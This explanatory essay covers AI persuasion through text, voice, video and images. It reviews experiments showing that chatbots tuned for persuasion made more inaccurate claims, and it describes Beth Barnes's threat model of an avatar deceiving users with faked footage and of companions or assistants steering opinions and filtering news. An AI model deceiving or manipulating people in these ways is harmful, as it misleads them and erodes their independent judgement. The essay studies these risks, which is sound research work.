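# How AI can influence people through images, video and voice, and where smell and touch set limits

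## What counts as AI influence, and how it is measured

AI influence is the effect that the output of AI systems has on what people believe, feel and do. Most research on it concerns text, the original medium of chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it). Developers have since added images, video, speech and animated faces, and chatbots can now also process a user's voice and face. Whether these additions make AI more influential than text alone depends a good deal on what researchers measure and what they compare it with.

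Suppose an AI system is used to persuade a city resident that the council should charge drivers to enter the centre because the buses would run faster. It can send her the argument as a chat message, speak it to her over the telephone, or send a video in which a lifelike face speaks it. The words may be the same each time. She can read the message at her own pace and skip half of it. On the telephone, she has to listen at the speaker's pace, and she also hears prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm, loudness and tone of speech. The video adds a face with an apparent age, sex and mood. She can answer the chat message or the telephone voice and get a reply fitted to what she said, but a recorded video can't respond to her.

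A modality is the form in which a message reaches a person: text, image, video, voice, touch or smell. A channel is a route by which signals pass between a system and a person. The return channel carries what the system receives from the person, such as words, clicks, tone of voice or facial expression. A recorded video and a live video call share a modality, but the call adds a return channel. An experiment that compares a text chat with a recorded video therefore changes both the modality and the return channel.

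Persuasion is a deliberate attempt to change what someone believes, feels or does through communication. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. An AI system that quotes bus speeds measured by engineers to a resident is persuading her, but it is manipulating her if it invents the figures or imitates her sister's voice. Many cases fall in between. David Rand, a senior author of two large studies of AI persuasion, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Experiments mostly measure how much people's beliefs, feelings or behaviour changed, not whether the means were fair, so a large effect is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

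### What current systems can generate

By late 2026 an ordinary customer could order all three versions of the argument. Still pictures are the cheapest to add. Google's image model Nano Banana 2 Lite costs $0.034 per picture, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*. *Introducing Gemini Omni* explains that Google's Gemini Omni models accept text, images, audio and video and return a video clip. The version of 5 November makes clips of up to 15 seconds with more natural speech and lets users edit them by conversation, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (2026), in *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型*, reported a price of $0.07 per second at 720p resolution, so a 15-second clip costs about a dollar. It also reported that the model keeps a person's face the same across camera angles and matches lips to speech more precisely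 than before.

Google has close competitors. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarises a November ranking based on human raters who compare clips without knowing which model made them. Built-in sound had become standard, and clips typically ran 15 to 30 seconds. At least one of the top three models had open weights, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on a private machine without having to accept safeguards like Google's. Google puts an invisible watermark in every clip. According to eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts*, it also makes users record themselves reading numbers aloud before it will build an avatar (an animated face or body through which a system speaks), and it held back tools for altering speech at launch.

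Live speech has changed the most in how it works. 吕 (2026) explains in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐* that OpenAI's first voice mode chained three programs. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third program read it out. Tone, emotion and background noise were lost at the first step. A speech-to-speech model can keep them because it takes in and produces audio directly. OpenAI moved to that design with GPT-4o in 2024, and its GPT-Live, released in July 2026, also listens while it speaks, so it can murmur agreement or stay silent while the user thinks. Google and ByteDance offer comparable services, and more than 150 million people have used ChatGPT by voice or dictation. In September, OpenAI opened the model to outside developers with custom voices and support for telephone lines, according to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.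 An update followed on 19 November, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026).

### How a persuasion experiment works

To test whether a message changes minds, researchers usually recruit people online and ask them how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to a treatment group, which receives the message, or a control group, which receives nothing or something irrelevant. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. In the better studies, researchers ask again weeks or months later.

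Researchers assign participants at random because people who would choose to discuss road charges with a chatbot probably differ from those who would not. Researchers also need a control group, since people's answers change even without a chatbot, because of the news or because they have answered the same question before.

Say 2,000 residents take part, half in each group, and both groups start with an average agreement of 48. After the conversation, the treatment group averages 58 and the control group 49. The treatment group rose by 10 points, but one of those points would have happened without the message, so the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups, 58 − 49 = 9 percentage points. If the averages a month later are 52.5 and 49, 3.5 points remain, about two fifths of the original effect.

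An average shift of nine points on an agreement scale could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved almost from one end to the other. When the outcome is a yes or a no, percentage points measure the change in the share of people instead. If 20% of the control group sign a petition and 33% of the treatment group do, the effect is 13 percentage points, although signing has become 65% more common. Studies in this literature use the same abbreviation for both kinds of figure, but there is no fixed way to convert a shift in opinion into a rise in signatures.

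To isolate the effect of a modality, an experimenter has to keep the words the same and vary only how they are delivered. This is hard because a script that reads well can sound stilted aloud, and because the formats being compared must also match in whether the person can reply. A fair test therefore compares a recorded video with a written message, and a talking avatar with a text chat.

### Believing, agreeing, acting and clicking

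Suppose the resident now sees a video in which the mayor appears to admit that the charge will pay for new council offices. A researcher could ask whether she thinks the mayor really said it (a belief about an event), ask whether she supports the charge (an attitude), or check whether she signed the petition against it (an action). An advertiser would more likely record whether she clicked on the video and report the click-through rate, the share of people shown an advertisement who click on it.

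Any of these outcomes can occur without the others. She may believe the clip is genuine and still favour the charge because she cares about the buses, or know it is fake and still like the mayor less afterwards. A click shows that something caught her attention, but she may have clicked out of curiosity or annoyance rather than agreement, and people often click before they have seen the argument. So a finding that viewers cannot tell generated faces from photographs, or that generated advertisements attract more clicks, does not show whether anyone's opinion changed.

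Attitude and action seem the most closely related kinds of influence, and until recently researchers on AI persuasion almost always measured attitudes and assumed that actions would follow. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested this assumption in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. In a written conversation that lasted seven minutes on average, an AI model tried to persuade the participant to sign. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and press the button. The researchers counted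 only people who completed every step.

The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also improved attitudes towards the petitions and, in the first experiment, raised donations to the sponsoring organisation by about 8 pence per person. Surprisingly, versions of the treatment that improved attitudes more did not reliably increase signing more. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five AI models, each with three types of conversation), the two effects had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

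These two coefficients are weak evidence on their own. Eight data points cannot rule out even a strong positive correlation, and the eight strategies differed little in how many signatures they gained, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which leaves little variation to correlate. The other results are more convincing. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for collecting signatures. In the first experiment, how much participants felt they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.87) but not with signing (−0.15). Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

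Changing people's minds and getting those who already agree to act seem to be separate effects. A voice or a face might therefore have little effect on one and a large effect on the other, and an experiment that measures only opinions will not show which it affects more.

### What text achieves on its own

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the main benchmark for text. According to the preprint, 76,977 UK adults each exchanged written messages with one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers told the model in each conversation to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges over nine minutes.

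The average effect was 9.4 points on the agreement scale, and 15.2 among people who had disagreed at the start. Some participants only read a 200-word message written by an AI. Conversation had a larger effect than the message, by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5, which puts the effect of the message alone at roughly 7 points. That lower figure is the right baseline for a recorded voice or a video, while a telephone agent or a live avatar should be compared with the conversation.

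The more persuasive versions differed from the less persuasive ones chiefly in how many claims they made that a fact-checker could look up. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points, but this doesn't establish that the claims caused the increase, because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims.

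Across the whole study, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but instructions to use information lowered accuracy in a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. With those instructions, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system with every setting tuned for persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points while making 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a source of persuasion, since telling one model to make things up made its claims less accurate without making it more persuasive.

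Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but the 9.4-point effect is on agreement with a policy, which is a different outcome. They also describe a US experiment by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and moved support by only 2 to 3 points out of 100. People hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on most of the 707 policy questions, so comparing a video about a candidate with a chat about a policy would compare topics as much as modalities. The experimental setting also makes the effect look larger than it would be in a campaign. An expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain objected that the UK participants were paid and briefed beforehand, which no campaign can count on.

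A second series of experiments compares AI with human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly matched 6,923 people with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to finalists and world champions of competitive debating. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group had a neutral chat with an AI.

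| Human persuader | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own transcripts. This narrowed the gap, and limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed closed it. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. With them, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Participants were poor at judging whether they were being told the truth. The share of a persuader's claims that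 were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

In the last experiment, AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, who normally talk to donors, had to type their messages in this experiment. They came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, and they increased giving by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, increased it by 21.3 pence.

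These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. A test with a new £1 bonus, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, found no detectable effect of either the AI or the human persuaders. The earlier UK study found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so the loss seems to continue well after most researchers stop measuring.

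The result on speed matters for voice and video because speech takes longer to deliver than text. A voice on the telephone cannot deliver 294 words in under a second, and a 15-second video clip has room for perhaps forty. If AI persuades better because it makes more claims, it would lose some of that advantage when speaking, unless tone of voice or a face made up for the loss. In writing, seeming more human did not make up for slower delivery. Participants rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one, but it persuaded them 4.2 points less.

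## How much information each sense takes in, and how much a person can use

A minute of video contains more than 100,000 times as much data as the words spoken in it. How much influence the extra data can add depends partly on how much of it a viewer takes in and uses. Linguists, engineers and neuroscientists have estimated both amounts in bits, though some of their estimates are much better supported than others.

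### Bits, rates and capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Less likely messages carry more. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, defined the information in a message x as the negative binary logarithm of its probability, a definition that *Interactive Inference* (2025) applies to the way people use computers:

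I(x) = −log₂ P(x)

An answer with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of information, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits. If the resident in the road-charge example is certain to refuse, her refusal carries no information.

The entropy of a source, H, is the average information in its messages, counting likely messages more heavily than unlikely ones. Noise destroys part of it on the way to the receiver, and Shannon's formula for the rate of transmission, R, subtracts that part:

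R = H(x) − H(x|y)

H(x) is the entropy of what the sender transmits each second, and H(x|y) is the uncertainty about x that remains once the receiver has heard y, the version that arrived. Suppose the resident answers one yes-or-no question per second over a bad telephone line, and both answers are equally likely, so H(x) is 1 bit per second. If the line flips one answer in ten, H(x|y) is 0.47 and R is 0.53 bits per second. The loss is much larger than a tenth because the listener doesn't know which answers are wrong.

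The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry per second when the sender chooses the best possible input. This is what people usually mean by its bandwidth. For a continuous signal, such as a sound or a voltage, the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the capacity as C = W log₂(1 + S/N), where W is the range of frequencies the channel passes, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise.

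Actual information rates often fall far below capacity. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister give the example of a typist copying a page of one repeated letter. She transmits almost no information, however fast she types. They are mainly interested in throughput, the amount of information per second that a person turns into judgements and actions.

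All such figures depend on a list of possible messages that sender and receiver share in advance. Unlike a keyboard, a street scene has no such list. For this reason, Lappin and Bell (2021) argue in *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* that visible information has no objective quantity in bits, and that what people can learn from a scene depends on where they stand, what they already know and what they are trying to do. Estimates for a whole sense are therefore rough at best, and numbers from tasks with clear right and wrong answers are more trustworthy.

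### What the senses send to the brain

Vision has the best-documented estimate. Koch and colleagues (2006), in *How much the eye tells the brain*, recorded from guinea-pig retinas with an electrode array while showing them natural scenes with various kinds of motion. They measured seven types of ganglion cell, the neurons whose fibres form the optic nerve, and found average rates of 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on the type. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, explain how this was scaled up to humans. The whole guinea-pig retina came to about 875,000 bits per second. A human retina has about a million ganglion cells, which gives roughly 10 million (10⁷) bits per second, a rate Koch and colleagues compared to an Ethernet connection. The calculation assumes that a human cell carries about as much information as a guinea-pig cell.

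Estimates at other points along the same path differ widely. Zheng and Meister begin with the cones, the light-sensitive cells used in daylight. A cone's voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts and noise of about 1 millivolt, and it can change about 20 times per second. The Shannon–Hartley theorem then gives each cone a capacity of 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye a combined capacity of 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so at 50 pulses per second per fibre and 2 bits per pulse, it could carry at most 100 million bits per second. Koch and colleagues' figure is ten times lower, in part because they measured the rate for natural scenes rather than the maximum.

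*The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives an even lower figure for the retina's output, a million bits per second. It estimates that only 10,000 of those bits reach the input layer of the visual cortex and that 100 or fewer enter awareness. Published figures for the optic nerve alone therefore vary by a factor of a hundred, but in every account the signal shrinks sharply as it moves inwards.

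For the other senses, most writers rely on a table that the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann published in the 1980s and the Danish science writer Tor Nørretranders popularized.

| Sense | Zimmermann's estimate (bits per second) | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 10,000,000 | Koch and colleagues' estimate is about the same |
| Touch | 1,000,000 | Measurements of single nerve fibres only |
| Hearing | 100,000 | About 8,000, from work in the 1950s |
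| Smell | 100,000 | No second estimate in Xie and Alanwar's review |
| Taste | 1,000 | No second estimate in Xie and Alanwar's review |

These entries add up to 11.2 million, which is probably the origin of the popular claim that the body sends the brain 11 million bits per second while the conscious mind handles 50. *Searching for the Majority*, a study of voluntary control, takes that claim from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. If the encyclopaedia's figure comes from the table, it is not independent evidence for the table's total.

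The estimate for touch is especially weak. Xie and Alanwar found no modern figure for the sense as a whole. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch-sensitive units. With each contact, a single nerve fibre conveys from a fraction of a bit to roughly one bit of information about the direction of a force or the curve of a surface. Neighbouring fibres respond to the same contact, so researchers can't simply add up the amounts, and a total for the hand would still leave out the rest of the body.

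The 1950s estimate for hearing is less than a tenth of Zimmermann's. It may be too low, because in later recordings a single fibre carried two to six times more information about natural sounds than about broadband noise.

Even if the table were accurate, it would be a poor guide to influence. In the table, touch has ten times the rate of hearing, and smell has the same rate as hearing, yet people argue, bargain and campaign almost entirely through sound and sight. Smell and touch affect social life in other ways, but neither has anything like the shared code of language, which can convey details such as a bus timetable.

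### How fast people speak, read and decide

Speech has such a code, and linguists can measure its rate fairly directly. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and three colleagues compared 17 languages. They calculated how hard it is to predict the next syllable and multiplied the result by the number of syllables per second, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research organisation. A syllable carries 5 bits in the least dense language, as if the listener had to pick it from 32 equally likely candidates, and 8 bits in the densest, equivalent to 256 candidates. Speakers of the denser languages talk more slowly, and nearly all the languages convey about 39 bits per second. At that rate, speakers produce almost eight syllables per second in a 5-bit language and about five in an 8-bit one.

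The figure of 39 bits per second measures the stream of syllables, including much that a listener could have guessed from the words before. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a paper on comparing speech with animal communication, cites an estimate of about 13 bits per second for the words themselves. Zheng and Meister calculate the same rate from the recommended narration speed of 160 words per minute, using five letters per word and only about 1 bit per letter because English is so predictable.

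One estimate for reading is 28 to 45 bits per second, because a reader's eye rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in 7 to 9 letters. Those rates equal 336 to 540 words per minute, and few people read that fast for long. Xie and Alanwar cite 238 words per minute for a young American adult reading non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second. Speed readers can reach 700 words per minute, but they understand less.

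The best-known number in this field is Zheng and Meister's estimate that people act on only about 10 bits per second. Their standard example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or ten letters per second. Meister explained to The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and choosing one of them takes about 10 bits. How hard she strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't affect the text. Her speed drops sharply when she copies random letters, so her fingers are evidently not what limits her.

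Other tasks give similar results. Tommy Cherry, a champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded, inspected a scrambled cube for 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. The arrangement contains 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits per second while hardly using his hands. A record-holder who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second, and another who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in 17.7. Professional players of the computer game StarCraft reach about 10 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives a lower figure of 3 to 4 bits per second for decisions that require people to control their attention.

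Ten bits per second is therefore a round number for a range of about 3 to 50, depending on the task. Zheng and Meister consider many of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two, but that hardly matters for their argument, because they put sensory input at about a billion (10⁹) bits per second, 100 million times more than people act on. If they had used Koch and colleagues' figure for the optic nerve instead, the ratio would still be a million.

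### Deliberate thought and unconscious control

Neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, they object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system's neurons and accounts for most of a person's throughput. For example, someone who trips on a kerb adjusts dozens of muscles before having time to decide anything. Sauerbrei told The New York Times in 2024 that including such signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

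The two positions are easier to reconcile than the reply's title suggests. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions per second, such as which face to turn. Each decision sets off a rich sequence of grips, finger movements and corrections that the spinal cord, muscles and cube itself help carry out. Zheng and Meister count the decisions, while Sauerbrei and Pruszynski want to count the movements as well.

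The limit on the rate of deliberate thought applies to most of the outcomes that persuasion researchers measure, because rating a policy, signing a petition and giving money are all deliberate acts. But a voice may seem trustworthy before the listener has thought about it, and the limit does not show how much influence of that kind is possible.

Zheng and Meister doubt that much information gets in unnoticed. They discuss experiments in which researchers raised kittens in rooms painted with vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines only within perhaps 20 degrees of vertical, and their visual cortex partly reorganised. Learning that the range of angles had shrunk from 180 degrees to 40 requires only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This supports Zheng and Meister's claim that unconscious learning can involve very little information. But a low bit count need not mean weak influence, since those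 two bits described an environment that changed the animals' brains.

### One minute of video

Suppose the resident watches a one-minute video in which a lifelike face argues for the road charge. High-definition streaming uses about 5 million bits per second, according to The New York Times, so her phone receives about 300 million bits. The spoken language carries 39 bits per second, or about 2,300 bits in total. At 10 bits per second, she can turn at most 600 bits into deliberate judgements and actions during that minute.

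| What the count includes | Bits per second | Bits in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| The words, at 1 bit per letter | 13 | 800 |
| The spoken language, by syllable | 39 | 2,300 |
| Telephone-quality sound | 4,750 to 23,850 | 285,000 to 1.4 million |
| High-definition video | 5 million | 300 million |
| The viewer's deliberate behaviour | 10 | 600 |

The video therefore contains about 128,000 times as many bits as the spoken language in it. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives a figure of 8 million bits per second for a high-quality YouTube stream, which would raise the ratio above 200,000. Her limit of 600 bits stays the same in either case, and she is unlikely to reach it, since people approach it only under pressure, as in professional typing or competitive gaming.

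Nearly all the additional data describes visual detail, such as the weave of a jacket, the leaves behind the speaker and the position of each strand of hair. If the speaker wore a different jacket, millions of bits would change, but the viewer would probably reach the same opinion. According to Zheng and Meister, most people have the illusion that they take in such a scene in full detail. Vision is sharp only near where the eye is looking, and guests at a dinner party who close their eyes can describe surprisingly little of the table in front of them.

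Designers of brain implants face the same mismatch. Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink is meant to solve a "bandwidth problem", because communicating with our fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through an implant, and suggest he use a telephone instead. Jiang accepts that implants can bring gains, particularly for people whose natural pathways are damaged. But he expects those gains to diminish as interfaces grow, because users still have to form, choose and confirm each thing they want to express.

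*Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for dividing work between people and AI agents, gives a higher estimate for pictures. It says a well-designed diagram conveys "orders of magnitude more bits per second" than a prose summary, though it notes that the upper limit of human vision is poorly known. A 1956 experiment that Zheng and Meister describe suggests a smaller gain. Fifty people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. All of them could name at least one object, most could name two, and only one person ever named three. If each object is one of about 1,000 familiar things, naming two conveys 20 bits in half a second, or 40 bits per second, which is roughly twice the rate of ordinary reading. A diagram that places the two bus routes side by side may still save the resident far more time than this rate suggests, because she doesn't have to search through the text.

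### Reading against listening

A typical person reads 238 words per minute, while narration runs at 160, so a reader takes in about 50% more words in the same time. One of the 294-word replies that beat the elite debaters takes about 74 seconds to read and 110 to hear.

This matters if a higher density of facts makes a message more persuasive, which the large UK study of text conversations suggested but did not establish. In the time people would need to read the 22 checkable claims made by a system tuned for persuasion, a voice could speak about 15. At 0.3 points per claim, speaking would reduce the system's persuasive effect by roughly 2 points out of 16. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that a spoken version would be only modestly less persuasive.

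Voice has an advantage when information goes from the person to the AI system. In a Finnish analysis cited by The New York Times, 168,000 volunteers typed 51 words per minute on average. At 1 bit per letter, that is about 4 bits per second, compared with 13 for someone speaking at a narrator's pace. A person can therefore tell an AI system about three times as much per minute by talking as by typing, not counting any information in how they sound. People who talk also spend less of the conversation composing replies, which leaves more time for the system's arguments and would offset some of the loss.

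### What the extra bits carry

Some of the data in a recording does matter to the listener. Xie and Alanwar note that the 39 bits per second of speech don't include prosody, the speaker's identity or emotion. These need very little capacity. If the resident knows 1,000 voices and recognises one as her sister's, she gains about 10 bits, and telling which of eight moods her sister is in adds 3 more. A text message could state both facts in a few words, but it wouldn't let her hear that the caller is her sister. If she trusts her sister, she may agree to a request from her that she would refuse from a stranger.

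An added channel can also change how a person perceives the others. When experimenters dub the syllable "ba" onto a film of a face mouthing "ga", people hear "da". The brain combines the senses according to how reliable each is at the moment, and it usually relies most on vision for location and on hearing for timing. None of this requires a deliberate choice, so it would not show up in the 10 bits.

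Pictures also fix details that words leave open. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that everyone else shared their own. Residents who read an AI system's message about congestion each imagine a different street, but an image can show them all the same ambulance stuck at the same junction.

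That picture would also look like evidence. The sentence "an ambulance was stuck there for ten minutes" is plainly somebody's claim, but footage seems to let viewers check the claim for themselves. Footage was persuasive because it was hard to produce without an event to film, not because of the number of bits it contains. AI has removed that difficulty, so viewers who still judge footage by the old standard will give it more weight than it deserves.

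### Whether narrow channels limit a very intelligent persuader

Sceptics of superhuman persuasion argue from limits like these that, beyond some point, more intelligence makes no difference. However intelligent an AI system is, it can affect a person only through what it can send, and it can plan only with what it can find out. A chess engine far stronger than any human can lose to a mediocre player if it starts with half its pieces, and a persuader that can send only text may be similarly handicapped.

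The argument works well against precise control, in which an AI system finds a few words that make a person do anything. Finding those words would require a detailed model of that person's brain. In an hour of conversation, a person reveals at most 36,000 bits (4.5 kilobytes) through deliberate behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate that specifying every connection in a human brain requires at most 50 terabytes, and that a person takes in less than 4 gigabytes in a hundred years. Both bounds are deliberately generous, but no plausible correction would bring either near 4.5 kilobytes. A system could still learn general facts about human brains from other sources, and researchers have used subtly altered images to shift what people perceive, but shifting perception is a much weaker form of influence than dictating actions.

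The argument is much weaker against ordinary persuasion, because changing someone's mind doesn't take much information. Whether someone signs a petition is a single bit, and a rating from 0 to 100 is less than 7 bits. The 200-word messages in the UK study contained about 1,000 bits, at 1 bit per letter, and moved people by roughly 7 points. Jiang explains that a short sentence can have a large effect because the speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, and the sentence only has to update them. For example, "The building is on fire" contains fewer than 30 bits by the same measure, and it can make everyone leave an office.

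Sceptics also point out that people influence one another through what they can give, such as money, status or company, and that a chatbot can offer little of this. Company may be the exception. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that a shortage of personal contact time is the main limit on existing persuasion. Campaigners get a few minutes with each voter, while friends and partners, who probably have far more influence, get years. An AI system could spend as many hours with someone as that person wanted.

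Barnes described three systems. The most powerful would be a charismatic avatar that can show users faked footage and sources. Users would know it may be lying, yet after talking to it for as long as they like, about half would trust it more than any other source for the next few days. The second would be a companion. About half of users would form an emotional bond with it over some months, and it would then affect their opinions as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. The third would be an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that about half of users would also rely on its advice where they can't check it, and let it filter their news.

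She gave the avatar a 15% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and the companion and the assistant 30% each. She called these "very made-up numbers". She expected progress because the entertainment industry would pay for realistic avatars and video anyway, and because it is easy to train AI to persuade when developers can ask people what they think after a conversation. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats. She expected convincing conversation, avatars and steerable video to be well developed within about five years. They were on general sale by late 2026.

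Barnes also listed reasons for doubt, one of which is close to the sceptics' position. Humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so a stranger shouldn't be able to change anyone's important decisions in a short conversation. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, despite all the campaigning in between. People had also long been able to fake photographs without doing much harm. She still thought a fabricated video made for one particular viewer might sway that person even if they knew it could be fake.

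So Barnes and the sceptics disagree more about how much contact AI systems will have with people, and how far people will come to trust them, than about the power of clever words. Barnes argued that a persuader doesn't need to change someone permanently in one conversation, as long as the person comes back before the effect wears off. Researchers have found that the effects of single conversations fade, which is consistent with her argument but doesn't show what repeated conversations would do.

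Information rates do little to settle the question. An hour of spoken conversation every day for a year would contain about 51 million bits of language, no more than ten seconds of high-definition video. But those conversations would last about 2,400 times as long in total as one of the nine-minute chats in the UK study.

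## Generated images in advertising and politics

A still picture is easy to add to a written message and, unlike a voice, doesn't slow the reader down. Any influence it has should therefore add to the text's, unless the picture distracts the reader from the argument or makes her suspicious of it.

### What a picture can do that a sentence cannot

Pictures are good at stopping people who would otherwise scroll past without reading. *AI Visual Rhetoric in 2025 Wildfires* (2026) cites earlier research in which visuals captured attention in crowded feeds, provoked emotional reactions and made messages easier to remember.

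Pictures can also suggest that something happened without anyone asserting it. A journalist can check a written claim that 20,000 people marched against the road charge, but if opponents post a picture of a packed square instead, viewers estimate the number themselves and there is no stated figure to check. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Scholz and Weidmann, 2025) tested this with social media pictures of protests, using an image generator to make the crowds larger or smaller. Compared with the originals, participants gave higher estimates for the enlarged crowds and lower ones for the reduced crowds. People tend to read the size of a crowd as the level of support for a cause, so a wrong estimate could mislead them about that support, although participants rated the crowd and not the cause.

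In March 2024, Maximilian Krah of the far-right German party AfD posted a TikTok video containing an AI-generated image of an endless crowd of migrants, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Aesthetics and the Politics of the German Far-Right* (2025). The image suggests that immigration is very high without giving a figure that a fact-checker could correct.

Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, distinguish between believing a false picture and believing the claim that accompanies it. People judge the picture using the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut that links anything that looks like a photograph to the real world, so they are more likely to believe a more lifelike picture. Whether they believe the claim depends more on the story and its context than on how realistic the picture looks.

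A picture can have some of these effects even if nobody mistakes it for a photograph. LSE's *Seeing is believing* (2025) describes 402 items of visual misinformation from Belgium, France, the UK and the US, and notes that the AI-generated ones were not always directly misleading. AI-generated items were the majority only in the US. In the other three countries, older methods such as cropping or mislabelling a real picture were more common.

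### Generated pictures against human-made ones

Advertisers have the most data on how people respond to generated pictures. In *The power of generative marketing*, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) used seven image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, to produce 10,320 synthetic images from 2,400 real marketing images. Human raters made 254,400 evaluations and often scored the synthetic images higher for quality, realism and aesthetics. The researchers then gave the same written brief to the generators and to freelance designers. The best synthetic images scored higher than the designers' images for creativity and for how much people liked the advertisement. The researchers also showed banner advertisements online more than 173,000 times, and AI-generated banners had a click-through rate up to 50% higher than a human-made image.

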